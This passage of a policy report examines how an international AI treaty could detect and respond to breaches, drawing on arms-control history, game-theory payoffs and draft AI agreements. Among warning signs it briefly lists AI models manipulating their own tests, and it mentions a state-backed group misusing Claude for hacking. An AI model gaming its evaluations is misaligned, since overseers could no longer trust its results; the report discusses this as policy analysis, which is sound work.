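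Computing power takes longer to acquire than ideas. Finke notes that the fastest-built data centre for frontier AI took about four months, and that the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months. Both times assume that the builder can get the chips. Stealing a model can be quicker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on chips that would enforce treaty rules, warn that tampering with one device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

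The victim of a secret breach could not use most of these routes. A hidden project publishes no papers, sells no access and keeps its staff from leaving. The follower in Gan's example progresses at first mainly by learning from the leader, but a country can't learn from a project it has not discovered. The lags in the table come from open competition, and a lead gained in secret during a pause might last longer than any of them. Such a lead might also take longer to gain, since the cheat would have to do without open recruitment, outside research and large chip orders.

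### Why a short lead could be decisive

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the length of a lead matters mainly in relation to how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second starts, but if it takes decades, several projects will probably advance side by side.

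The main reason to expect a fast transition is that AI could take over AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better AI would do more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is above 1 and AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the one before. Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress that r could well be above 1.

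An original calculation shows how much depends on r. It assumes that the first doubling takes a month, computing power stays constant, and a rival follows the same path three months behind.

| r | Time for the leader to become about 1,000 times as efficient | Leader's advantage over its rival at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 months | 1.5 times |
| 1.0 | 10 months | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 72 times |

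The lead is three months in every row. When r is 0.8, this lead gives a smaller advantage than the gap Mozilla measured between today's open and closed models, as far as the two can be compared. When r is 1.2, the leader's software is temporarily 72 times as efficient as its rival's. Researchers can't reliably distinguish an r of 0.8 from one of 1.2 with the available data, so they can't determine whether a three-month lead would be decisive.

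Davidson and Tom Houlden attempted a fuller forecast in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that fully automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates start from the point when AI can do everything that human AI researchers do, and they rest largely on judgement. The usual objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. This objection is stronger under a treaty, because a hidden project would probably have few chips.

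Even at an r of 1.2, the rival would reach the same point three months later if nobody stopped it. To make its advantage last, the leader would have to use those three months to block its rival, perhaps by sabotaging the rival's data centres through a cyberattack. The British and American hacking tests offer some support for this, since the best models now complete most steps of an attack on a simulated company network without help. However, that network had no defenders, and a government would guard its main AI project much more closely.

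Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, and thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far better technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses. But the coalition had spent years building the aircraft and missiles it used, and a state with only the designs for better weapons would still have to manufacture them.

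A country might also pull ahead through economic growth, without attacking anyone, a possibility Davidson considers in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). If every economy grows at the same steady rate, a country that starts earlier stays ahead by the same proportion. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, that lead widens. Suppose the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, grew by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 3 per cent. Its economy would overtake the rest of the world combined after nearly five years and would be ten times as large after 15. The rest of the world would have to stay behind for all that time, which is much longer than any lead in the table of measured lags.

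### Why a lead might not become power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that such growth is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

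In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to the rise and fall of great powers. He argues that countries gain lasting advantage more by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy than by inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States overtook other industrial powers, largely because it had enough trained mechanical engineers to use machine tools across many industries. On this view, a country that broke an AI treaty to get a better model would gain little without the engineers, companies and infrastructure to use it. It would also have trouble using the model widely while keeping it secret.

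These arguments are persuasive about the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research and hacking, where a government needs no customers, few new buildings and only a small staff. A cheat might therefore be able to use its lead in the activities that could extend it. Building weapons is slower, because factories, test ranges and trained crews take years to prepare even if the design is perfect.

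Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even very capable AI would struggle to give a state a safe first strike. The attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, disable them almost simultaneously and stop whatever survived. The US Department of Defense estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 600 warheads, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about one in 400.

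The assumption of independence favors the defender, since one successful attack on a command system could disable many weapons at once. But the attacker would have to be almost certain that the attack would work, and could hardly test it in advance. A nuclear deterrent protects a state mainly against attack or conquest, so it would not stop a rival from growing richer or gradually gaining influence over other countries.

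### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The American monopoly lasted 49 months, seven times the average lead that Epoch AI measured between American and Chinese models. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs.

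The lead brought so little control partly because the United States had a working design but few bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had only nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. American leaders also never tried to use the monopoly to impose their will on the Soviet Union by force, although a few public figures urged them to threaten war. Bostrom suggests that they may have held back because of moral limits, uncertainty about the outcome and the difficulty of getting a government to agree on such a plan. A different government might have acted differently. The monopoly may still have deterred a Soviet attack on western Europe.

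The American nuclear lead ended sooner than US officials expected. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists had help from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and their first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. They also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. A country whose rival secretly breached an AI treaty would not know that the rival's new system worked.

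The American atomic monopoly is good evidence that being first does not automatically bring dominance. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because an atomic bomb could not help its owners design the next one or sabotage a rival's laboratory. If r is well below 1, an AI lead would behave more like the atomic monopoly, and the rival would have time to catch up. If r is well above 1, an AI lead could be worth far more than the atomic monopoly was, even if it lasted only a few months.

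### When belief in dominance is enough

Measurements of today's models cannot settle whether one breach could bring lasting dominance, because these models still depend on people for much of their research and the fear is about systems that could do all of it. Governments would therefore have to guess when deciding whether to cheat or whether to trust a rival. The same facts may lead them to different guesses, depending on the size of the present gap. Finke points out that the gap between the leading state and the next one may strongly affect what each wants from an agreement. A state seven months behind might see a secret project as its only chance to catch up, while the leader might see one as a way to make its lead permanent.

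Even a small chance of lasting dominance could tempt a government to cheat, according to an original calculation for this report. It uses Gan's example payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint and assumes that a breach is worth 10 if it leads to lasting dominance, but 2.2, slightly less than obeying, if it brings only a temporary lead. If nobody could detect the breach, a government would gain on average by cheating once it put the chance of dominance above 4 per cent.

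Now suppose the government is fairly sceptical. It sees an even chance of getting ahead, of staying ahead if it does, and of turning a lasting lead into dominance. The chance of dominance is then one in eight, and the average payoff from undetected cheating is about 3.2. That is more than the 2.5 from obeying, and almost exactly the T in Gan's baseline. A government can therefore think dominance is unlikely and still be tempted to cheat, as long as it values dominance highly enough and doesn't fear losing control of what it builds.

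The belief that one breach could bring lasting dominance may tempt governments to cheat even if it is false. If Groves had been running a secret AI project, his estimate of a 20-year lead would have made a breach look far more valuable than it was. Better evidence about how quickly leads disappear might reduce the temptation, but only for governments that accept that evidence.

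## Case records: arms treaties in which a breach promised military advantage

Most of the people who broke the ozone rules were traders and factory owners, and their governments had little reason to protect them. With arms treaties, governments themselves have cheated to gain an advantage over a rival. Those governments could not expect the lasting dominance that some people expect from AI, but a state with a secret AI project would have motives much closer to theirs than to a smuggler's.

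### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their largest warships. Japan could keep three-fifths as much battleship tonnage as Britain or the United States. The treaty also capped the size of individual ships but did not provide for inspectors.

Members cheated, but mostly by small amounts. Downs and colleagues list two American aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser that were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The US Navy justified its carriers with a clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection on existing ships. The carrier case was arguably a dispute over wording, the kind of problem the managerial school expects, but the cruisers are hard to explain that way.

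Downs and colleagues also list the *Yamato*, a Japanese battleship that weighed 95 per cent more than announced and carried 18-inch guns instead of 16-inch ones. But the ship did not breach the treaty, because Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving, its obligations ended in December 1936, and its shipyard laid the keel in November 1937. Japan got its largest advantage by leaving openly. Its rivals had seven years between the notice and the day the ship entered service, although American intelligence underestimated the size of its guns for most of the war. A state that openly left an AI treaty might give its rivals only months to respond.

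*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why the naval limits needed no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one through spies or the press. A small excess of tonnage, which spies could not measure, would not decide a war. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, found that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about. The treaty could survive these violations because they were too small to overturn the naval balance.

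### Why a state may refuse inspectors

The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked such limits. Britain did not want inspectors to discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, because France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

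Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem explains much of why arms control is rare. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If future payoffs count almost as much as present ones, a deal without inspectors can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side of the formula is the benefit of the deal multiplied by the chance of losing it because the new weapons appear or the other state discovers the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

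If spies and satellites cannot make τ high enough, inspectors can raise it. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government win a war against the state they are inspecting. A state can therefore safely allow only so much openness. If deterring a breach takes more openness than that, the two sides cannot make a deal.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of one of his security offices. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, and it was also responsible for his personal safety. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the Central Intelligence Agency had already infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was still hiding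 something, and this belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

In the model, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Monitoring could then be good enough to reveal any breach at once, and the other state would respond just as it would have without a treaty. For AI, much depends on how quickly a breach is detected, because a country that has paused its own research and learns of a breach six months late is worse off than if it had never signed.

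Negotiators have sometimes found ways to make inspections reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

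*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible equivalent for AI, in which chips would use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing what it was for. Daley says that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture. He also warns that data that looks harmless today might reveal much more to a future AI system, so a government has to consider what its rival could learn from stored records years later.

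### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, banned a class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of a breach could consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too, until he visited their old sites in December 1991. If his superiors believed the same, they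 may have cheated partly out of fear, as states do in a trust dilemma. Because the convention had no inspections, it would have given them no way to find out that they were wrong.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues disproved this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Researchers later traced CFC-11 to eastern China in a similar way. But Meselson's team could investigate in the city only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

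Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that the United States, Britain and Russia then set up a special process to bring Russia back into compliance. The process stalled within a few years, before Western visitors had seen the main Russian military laboratories.

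Of all these cases, Biopreparat most resembles a secret national AI project. Consultation failed because the Soviet government did not want to comply and could give an innocent explanation that nobody could check. The Soviet Union hid the scale of a programme with tens of thousands of staff for about 15 years, which counts against Katzke and Futerman's argument that a project to build superintelligence would be almost impossible to hide. The breach did not give the Soviet Union dominance, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

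How easily a state can hide an AI project depends partly on the equipment the project uses. Drawing on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), Daley contrasts missile silos, which satellites can photograph, with a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon. Large AI data centres fall between these. They are easy to see from outside, but the same chips can serve customers, scientists and the armed forces.

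A government that detects a breach must also convince others. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxic "yellow rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts reports that the administration's failure to prove the accusation led many friendly governments to distrust later American evidence about other countries.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

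In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. To deal with suspected breaches they set up the Standing Consultative Commission. Each government appointed a commissioner, and the two delegations met in private, usually in Geneva, at least twice a year. They could ask questions, exchange information and agree on procedures, but they could not rule that a side was in breach or impose a penalty. The commission's formal powers were even weaker than those under the ozone treaty, whose parties can suspend a member's treaty rights.

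The complaints process worked well during the 1970s. An account that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the Senate in 1978 describes several cases. In 1975 the United States complained that Soviet technicians were using an air-defence radar during missile tests in a way the ABM Treaty might prohibit, and the Soviets stopped soon afterwards. The Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view of its satellites, and the United States later made the shelters smaller.

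In one case the Soviet Union reported itself, as states do under the ozone treaty. In March 1976 its delegation admitted that it was late in dismantling 41 old launchers and promised to finish by June. It also accepted an American demand that no more of the replacement missile submarines begin sea trials until it had finished, and it kept both promises.

Rivals needed more than talks to manage breaches, and satellites let each side check the other's answers. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 because satellites were not yet good enough to check it, and that the 1972 agreements succeeded because satellites had become good enough by then. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A delegation in Geneva therefore had to assume that the other side might already have photographs of anything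 it denied.

Both countries' arsenals were also so large that a small breach could not change the balance. The 41 late launchers were less than 3 per cent of the Soviet Union's land-based missile force, and the United States had thousands of warheads to retaliate with. Waiting three months for the Soviet Union to remove the launchers therefore carried almost no risk for the United States.

Each side was also free to respond in kind. Both continued their weapons research, and either could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger. Both governments knew what might happen if the commission's talks failed, so the commission did not need to threaten anyone.

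Two AI powers could easily set up a similar commission, but the conditions that made the original work would be harder to reproduce. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not the training run inside it. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, even a small breach would be too urgent for slow discussion. The injured side's freedom to respond is the only one of these conditions that negotiators could secure just by writing it into the treaty.

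### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty was meant to keep the United States and the Soviet Union vulnerable to each other's missiles, so that neither would dare to strike first. A nationwide missile defence needs large radars, which took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build, so negotiators restricted these as well as the interceptors. Each country could build new early-warning radars only along its periphery, facing outward. Because the treaty limited the part of a missile defence that took longest to build, each side would have years to respond to a breach.

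The Krasnoyarsk radar, which Chayes and Chayes cite as a case where patient complaint succeeded, broke this rule. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. American intelligence discovered it under construction in July 1983. The work had probably gone unnoticed for one or two years, although one of the buildings was to be 270 feet tall. Koch, Scheber and Guthe describe the dispute that followed in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018).

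The Soviet Union's motive is still uncertain. Former Soviet officials say the military wanted to close a gap in its early-warning system, and that building at a lawful site near Norilsk, on permafrost, would have been difficult and expensive. Officials in the US Defense Department thought the chosen location was better suited to guiding interceptors in a nationwide defence. Koch and colleagues think either motive, or both, may have been behind the decision.

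The Soviet government reportedly expected the United States to find the radar quickly and dismiss it as a technical violation. This counts against Chayes and Chayes's view that likely discovery is a deterrent in itself, since Soviet leaders thought discovery would do them little harm.

The Americans raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission within months. Soviet delegates replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and that nobody could judge it before it was switched on. The commission made no progress, and from 1985 foreign ministers and heads of government took over. The Soviet Union offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition. In September 1989, more than six years after the discovery, Mikhail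 Gorbachev agreed to demolish the radar without conditions.

The American government imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In 1986 President Reagan cited Soviet violations in general when he stopped observing the limits in SALT II. In March 1987 he called compliance with existing treaties an essential condition for new ones, but nine months later he signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that also published the study by Koch and colleagues, considers this typical and argues that the government avoids acting on breaches in order to protect the arms control process.

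Koch and colleagues attribute the outcome to persistent American pressure and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. They concede that an earlier Soviet leader might have held out longer. They also studied German rearmament after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea. Of the four cases, only Krasnoyarsk ended peacefully in compliance. They chose each case because a state had cheated, so the sample cannot show how often treaties deter cheating.

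The long negotiations did little harm to the United States because the radar was never finished. A country might also have time to negotiate over an unfinished data centre, but a secret training run could be over before the first meeting.

### Iklé's question: after detection, what?

Long before Krasnoyarsk, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that governments thought too much about detecting violations and too little about how they would respond. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) examined four possible consequences of detection: a reaction from world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and measures that go further. Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts summarises.

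Iklé expected world opinion to do little to deter violations, because people soon forget them. He thought sanctions would deter cautious governments more than bold ones, and that the injured country might hesitate to respond if doing so put policies it cared about more at risk. The history of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fits this prediction quite well.

Iklé also doubted that the threat of restoring the military balance would deter cheating. If the worst outcome is a return to having no treaty, a country may feel that it has nothing to lose by cheating or, as he put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In Gan's baseline example, this threat deters cheating with only a 32 per cent chance of detection, because both countries gain a lot from the treaty. But if one country valued mutual restraint at only 1.1, compared with 1.0 for a race, the chance of detection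 would have to be about 95 per cent.

Iklé proposed threatening more than restoration. The injured country would have to show that it was ready to spend more on defence and risk fiercer competition, leaving the cheating country worse off than if the treaty had never existed. In the same example, if a country caught cheating ended up at −1 instead of 1.0, a 50 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But these measures would also harm the injured country, and Iklé was pessimistic about whether governments would be willing to accept that.

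### The dispute over test-ban inspections

Iklé wrote while governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley notes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation.

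A calculation made for this report, using invented numbers, shows why science could not have settled how many inspections were needed. Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. With Gan's baseline payoffs, seven inspections would deter cheating but three would not. If the secret tests were worth a little less to the cheat, three would be enough, and if they were worth much more, even seven would be too few.

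Daley expects similar disputes over AI. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. The rival's domestic critics then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology may make this worse if it also makes spying easier.

He considers a weaker bargain than a limit on AI. Each side would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so both could continue developing AI without taking the other by surprise. He thinks this would appeal to them only if both expected to go on competing, neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would not want to warn anyone. If so, governments would be least willing to exchange warnings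 when a breach would be most dangerous.

*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported in September that American and Chinese officials had so far proposed a more modest step, notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The presidents' summit later that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). An alert system would be compatible with an open race, because neither country loses its lead by reporting an accident.

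### The charge that China would sign in order to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that China wants an AI treaty because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to. China is also behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

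Their evidence is mostly indirect. They say China has taken the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They cite the smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips and a hacking campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-backed group used the company's Claude model against about 30 targets. They also compare China with the Soviet Union and interwar Germany.

The trade record is the most relevant of these because it concerns promises that China made. Chip smugglers break American export rules, which China never agreed to. The hacking shows hostility, but not what China would do under a treaty. None of this evidence shows what Chinese leaders have decided about an AI agreement.

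The argument that China is more likely to cheat because it is behind is stronger, and it doesn't depend on any view of the Chinese government's character. In the models discussed earlier, the trailing country usually has more to gain from a breach. By the same reasoning, the United States would be more likely than China to cheat if it fell behind. American courts might also do little to restrain a classified government project they did not know about.

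Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody can verify limits on AI, since the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email. This is a good objection to a treaty that restricts how people use AI, but a weaker one to a limit on training, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity before there is a model to use.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, are more hopeful about verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they draw on past cooperation to ask how the two countries could turn broad safety promises into specific claims that each could check. They discuss methods based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure, and acknowledge that some are much further developed than others. Their collaboration is not evidence of what either government intends. But China's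 intentions would matter less if the methods worked, because Coe and Vaynman's model does not assume that either state is honest, although it does assume that a state will respond if it discovers a breach.

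## Draft AI agreements: what happens after a breach is found

Proposals for AI agreements include several responses to a discovered breach. The parties could help the offender return to compliance, impose penalties that grow with the offence, rely on chips that block forbidden work, or release the injured state from its own promise to hold back. Some writers also propose threatening sabotage, with or without a treaty.

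### The MIRI draft

The most detailed breach clauses come from Scher and colleagues, who borrowed much of their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that suspects a breach notifies the state it suspects, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, whereas the ozone procedure allows three months for a reply. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council can call a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another member may watch it and search anyone who leaves. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

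Protective actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The draft treats them as a last resort, so except in emergencies a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But it does not need permission to attack. It must publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The other members promise not to regard a measured attack as provocative, though a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to keep that promise while a rival bombs its data centres.

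The council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding against itself, including a finding that its own attack had gone too far. The council's graduated penalties might therefore work against smaller members, but in a dispute between the United States and China, each would have only the measures it could take alone, from sanctions to force.

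By contrast, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could similarly let an inspection go ahead unless both powers objected. The host could still refuse entry, but it would then be openly in breach. States might also hesitate to request inspections. By 2025 no member of the chemical convention had requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because one that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

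The draft is lenient in some ways. A government that discovers an illegally large training run on its territory must report and halt it, but the treaty's technical body may later let it resume. Each member must also set up a secure channel for researchers to report banned discoveries they made by accident. But under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Taken literally, this covers a company that miscounted its operations and went 1 per cent over the limit, so a government might hesitate to report such a mistake.

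### Pauses and warning signs

Treaties with lower compute limits would catch more accidental violators. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The 10<sup>21</sup> threshold comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Sixteen H100 chips could pass that threshold in less than a day, so a university laboratory could break the rule without noticing. The same chips would need about 20 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so only a large developer could break a limit set there.

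Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which developers above a threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. An institute could order a pause as a precaution without accusing anyone of cheating, which might make pauses easier to accept than sanctions. But the institutes could pause only the projects they knew about. Developers could also dispute the orders because the review acknowledges that testing AI models is an immature science and cannot certify that a system is safe.

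Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs and on which activities would slow down or stop if those signs appeared. The signs include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, models that manipulate their own tests, and unusual growth in the use of computing power. Agreeing early would settle questions that governments would otherwise argue about in a crisis. They could handle breaches the same way, by listing the facts that would trigger each response.

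Wagman, who wants to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly", once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering that applies pressure in stages. A country with weak controls that agrees to a plan for fixing them goes on a "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and members may have to take countermeasures against them. The grey list carries no fine, but Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, that it reduced the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of national output. Such pressure may well move a government that has neglected its banks, but it would probably act too slowly on one that expected a decisive military lead within a year.

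OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to require safeguards before each step up in capability. A breach procedure has to deal with a company that went ahead without the safeguards. That company would already have its stronger model, and its competitors could neither search its offices nor fine it, so a deal among companies would probably need governments to handle breaches.

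### Throttling and sabotage

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage China to sign a deal that binds both countries. If throttling meant cutting off chips or other goods, the United States could also use the threat to deter a breach, by lifting its restrictions when China signed and restoring them if China cheated. The restored restrictions would take effect slowly, however, because China could keep using the chips it already had. China would need its own threat to deter an American breach, and could perhaps use its dominance in refining rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need.

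Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need very little enforcement. They discuss a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They accept that a project to build superintelligence would probably cause conflict, but think that once leaders understood this, "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough". They also doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, penalties are unnecessary in a trust dilemma and too weak in a prisoner's dilemma.

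However, fear of war is also a harsh penalty. Katzke and Futerman's treaty could have a mild procedure because each state would keep a severe threat outside that procedure, such as a limited attack on its rival's data centres.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a strategy on such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by attacking power supplies and data centres. This deterrence works without a treaty and applies to countries that would never sign one. But a state can sabotage only what it has found, and it must judge the evidence alone, with no committee to clear an innocent country before the attack.

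As precedents for its protective actions, the MIRI draft cites Stuxnet, a computer program that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The airstrikes were necessary partly because Stuxnet had only delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage could also delay a determined AI power, but the attacker would probably have to repeat it.

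### Limits built into chips

Chips could enforce some rules without a committee decision. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor. In one version, this processor only proves to other states what the chip has been doing, and states respond to a breach themselves. In the other, it enforces a set of rules. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks. Changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most members, so no government could suddenly abandon them.

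Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relied on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforced the rules automatically. If one side secretly learned to disable the automatic rules on its own chips, they would still restrict its rival's chips. The cheating side might even be able to block a change in the rules by withholding its signature. If the chips only reported, the rival could resume development as soon as it learned of the breach. Automatic rules would be better if a breach could be decisive before anyone could respond, perhaps within hours, but Aarne and Petrie do not currently find that scenario plausible.

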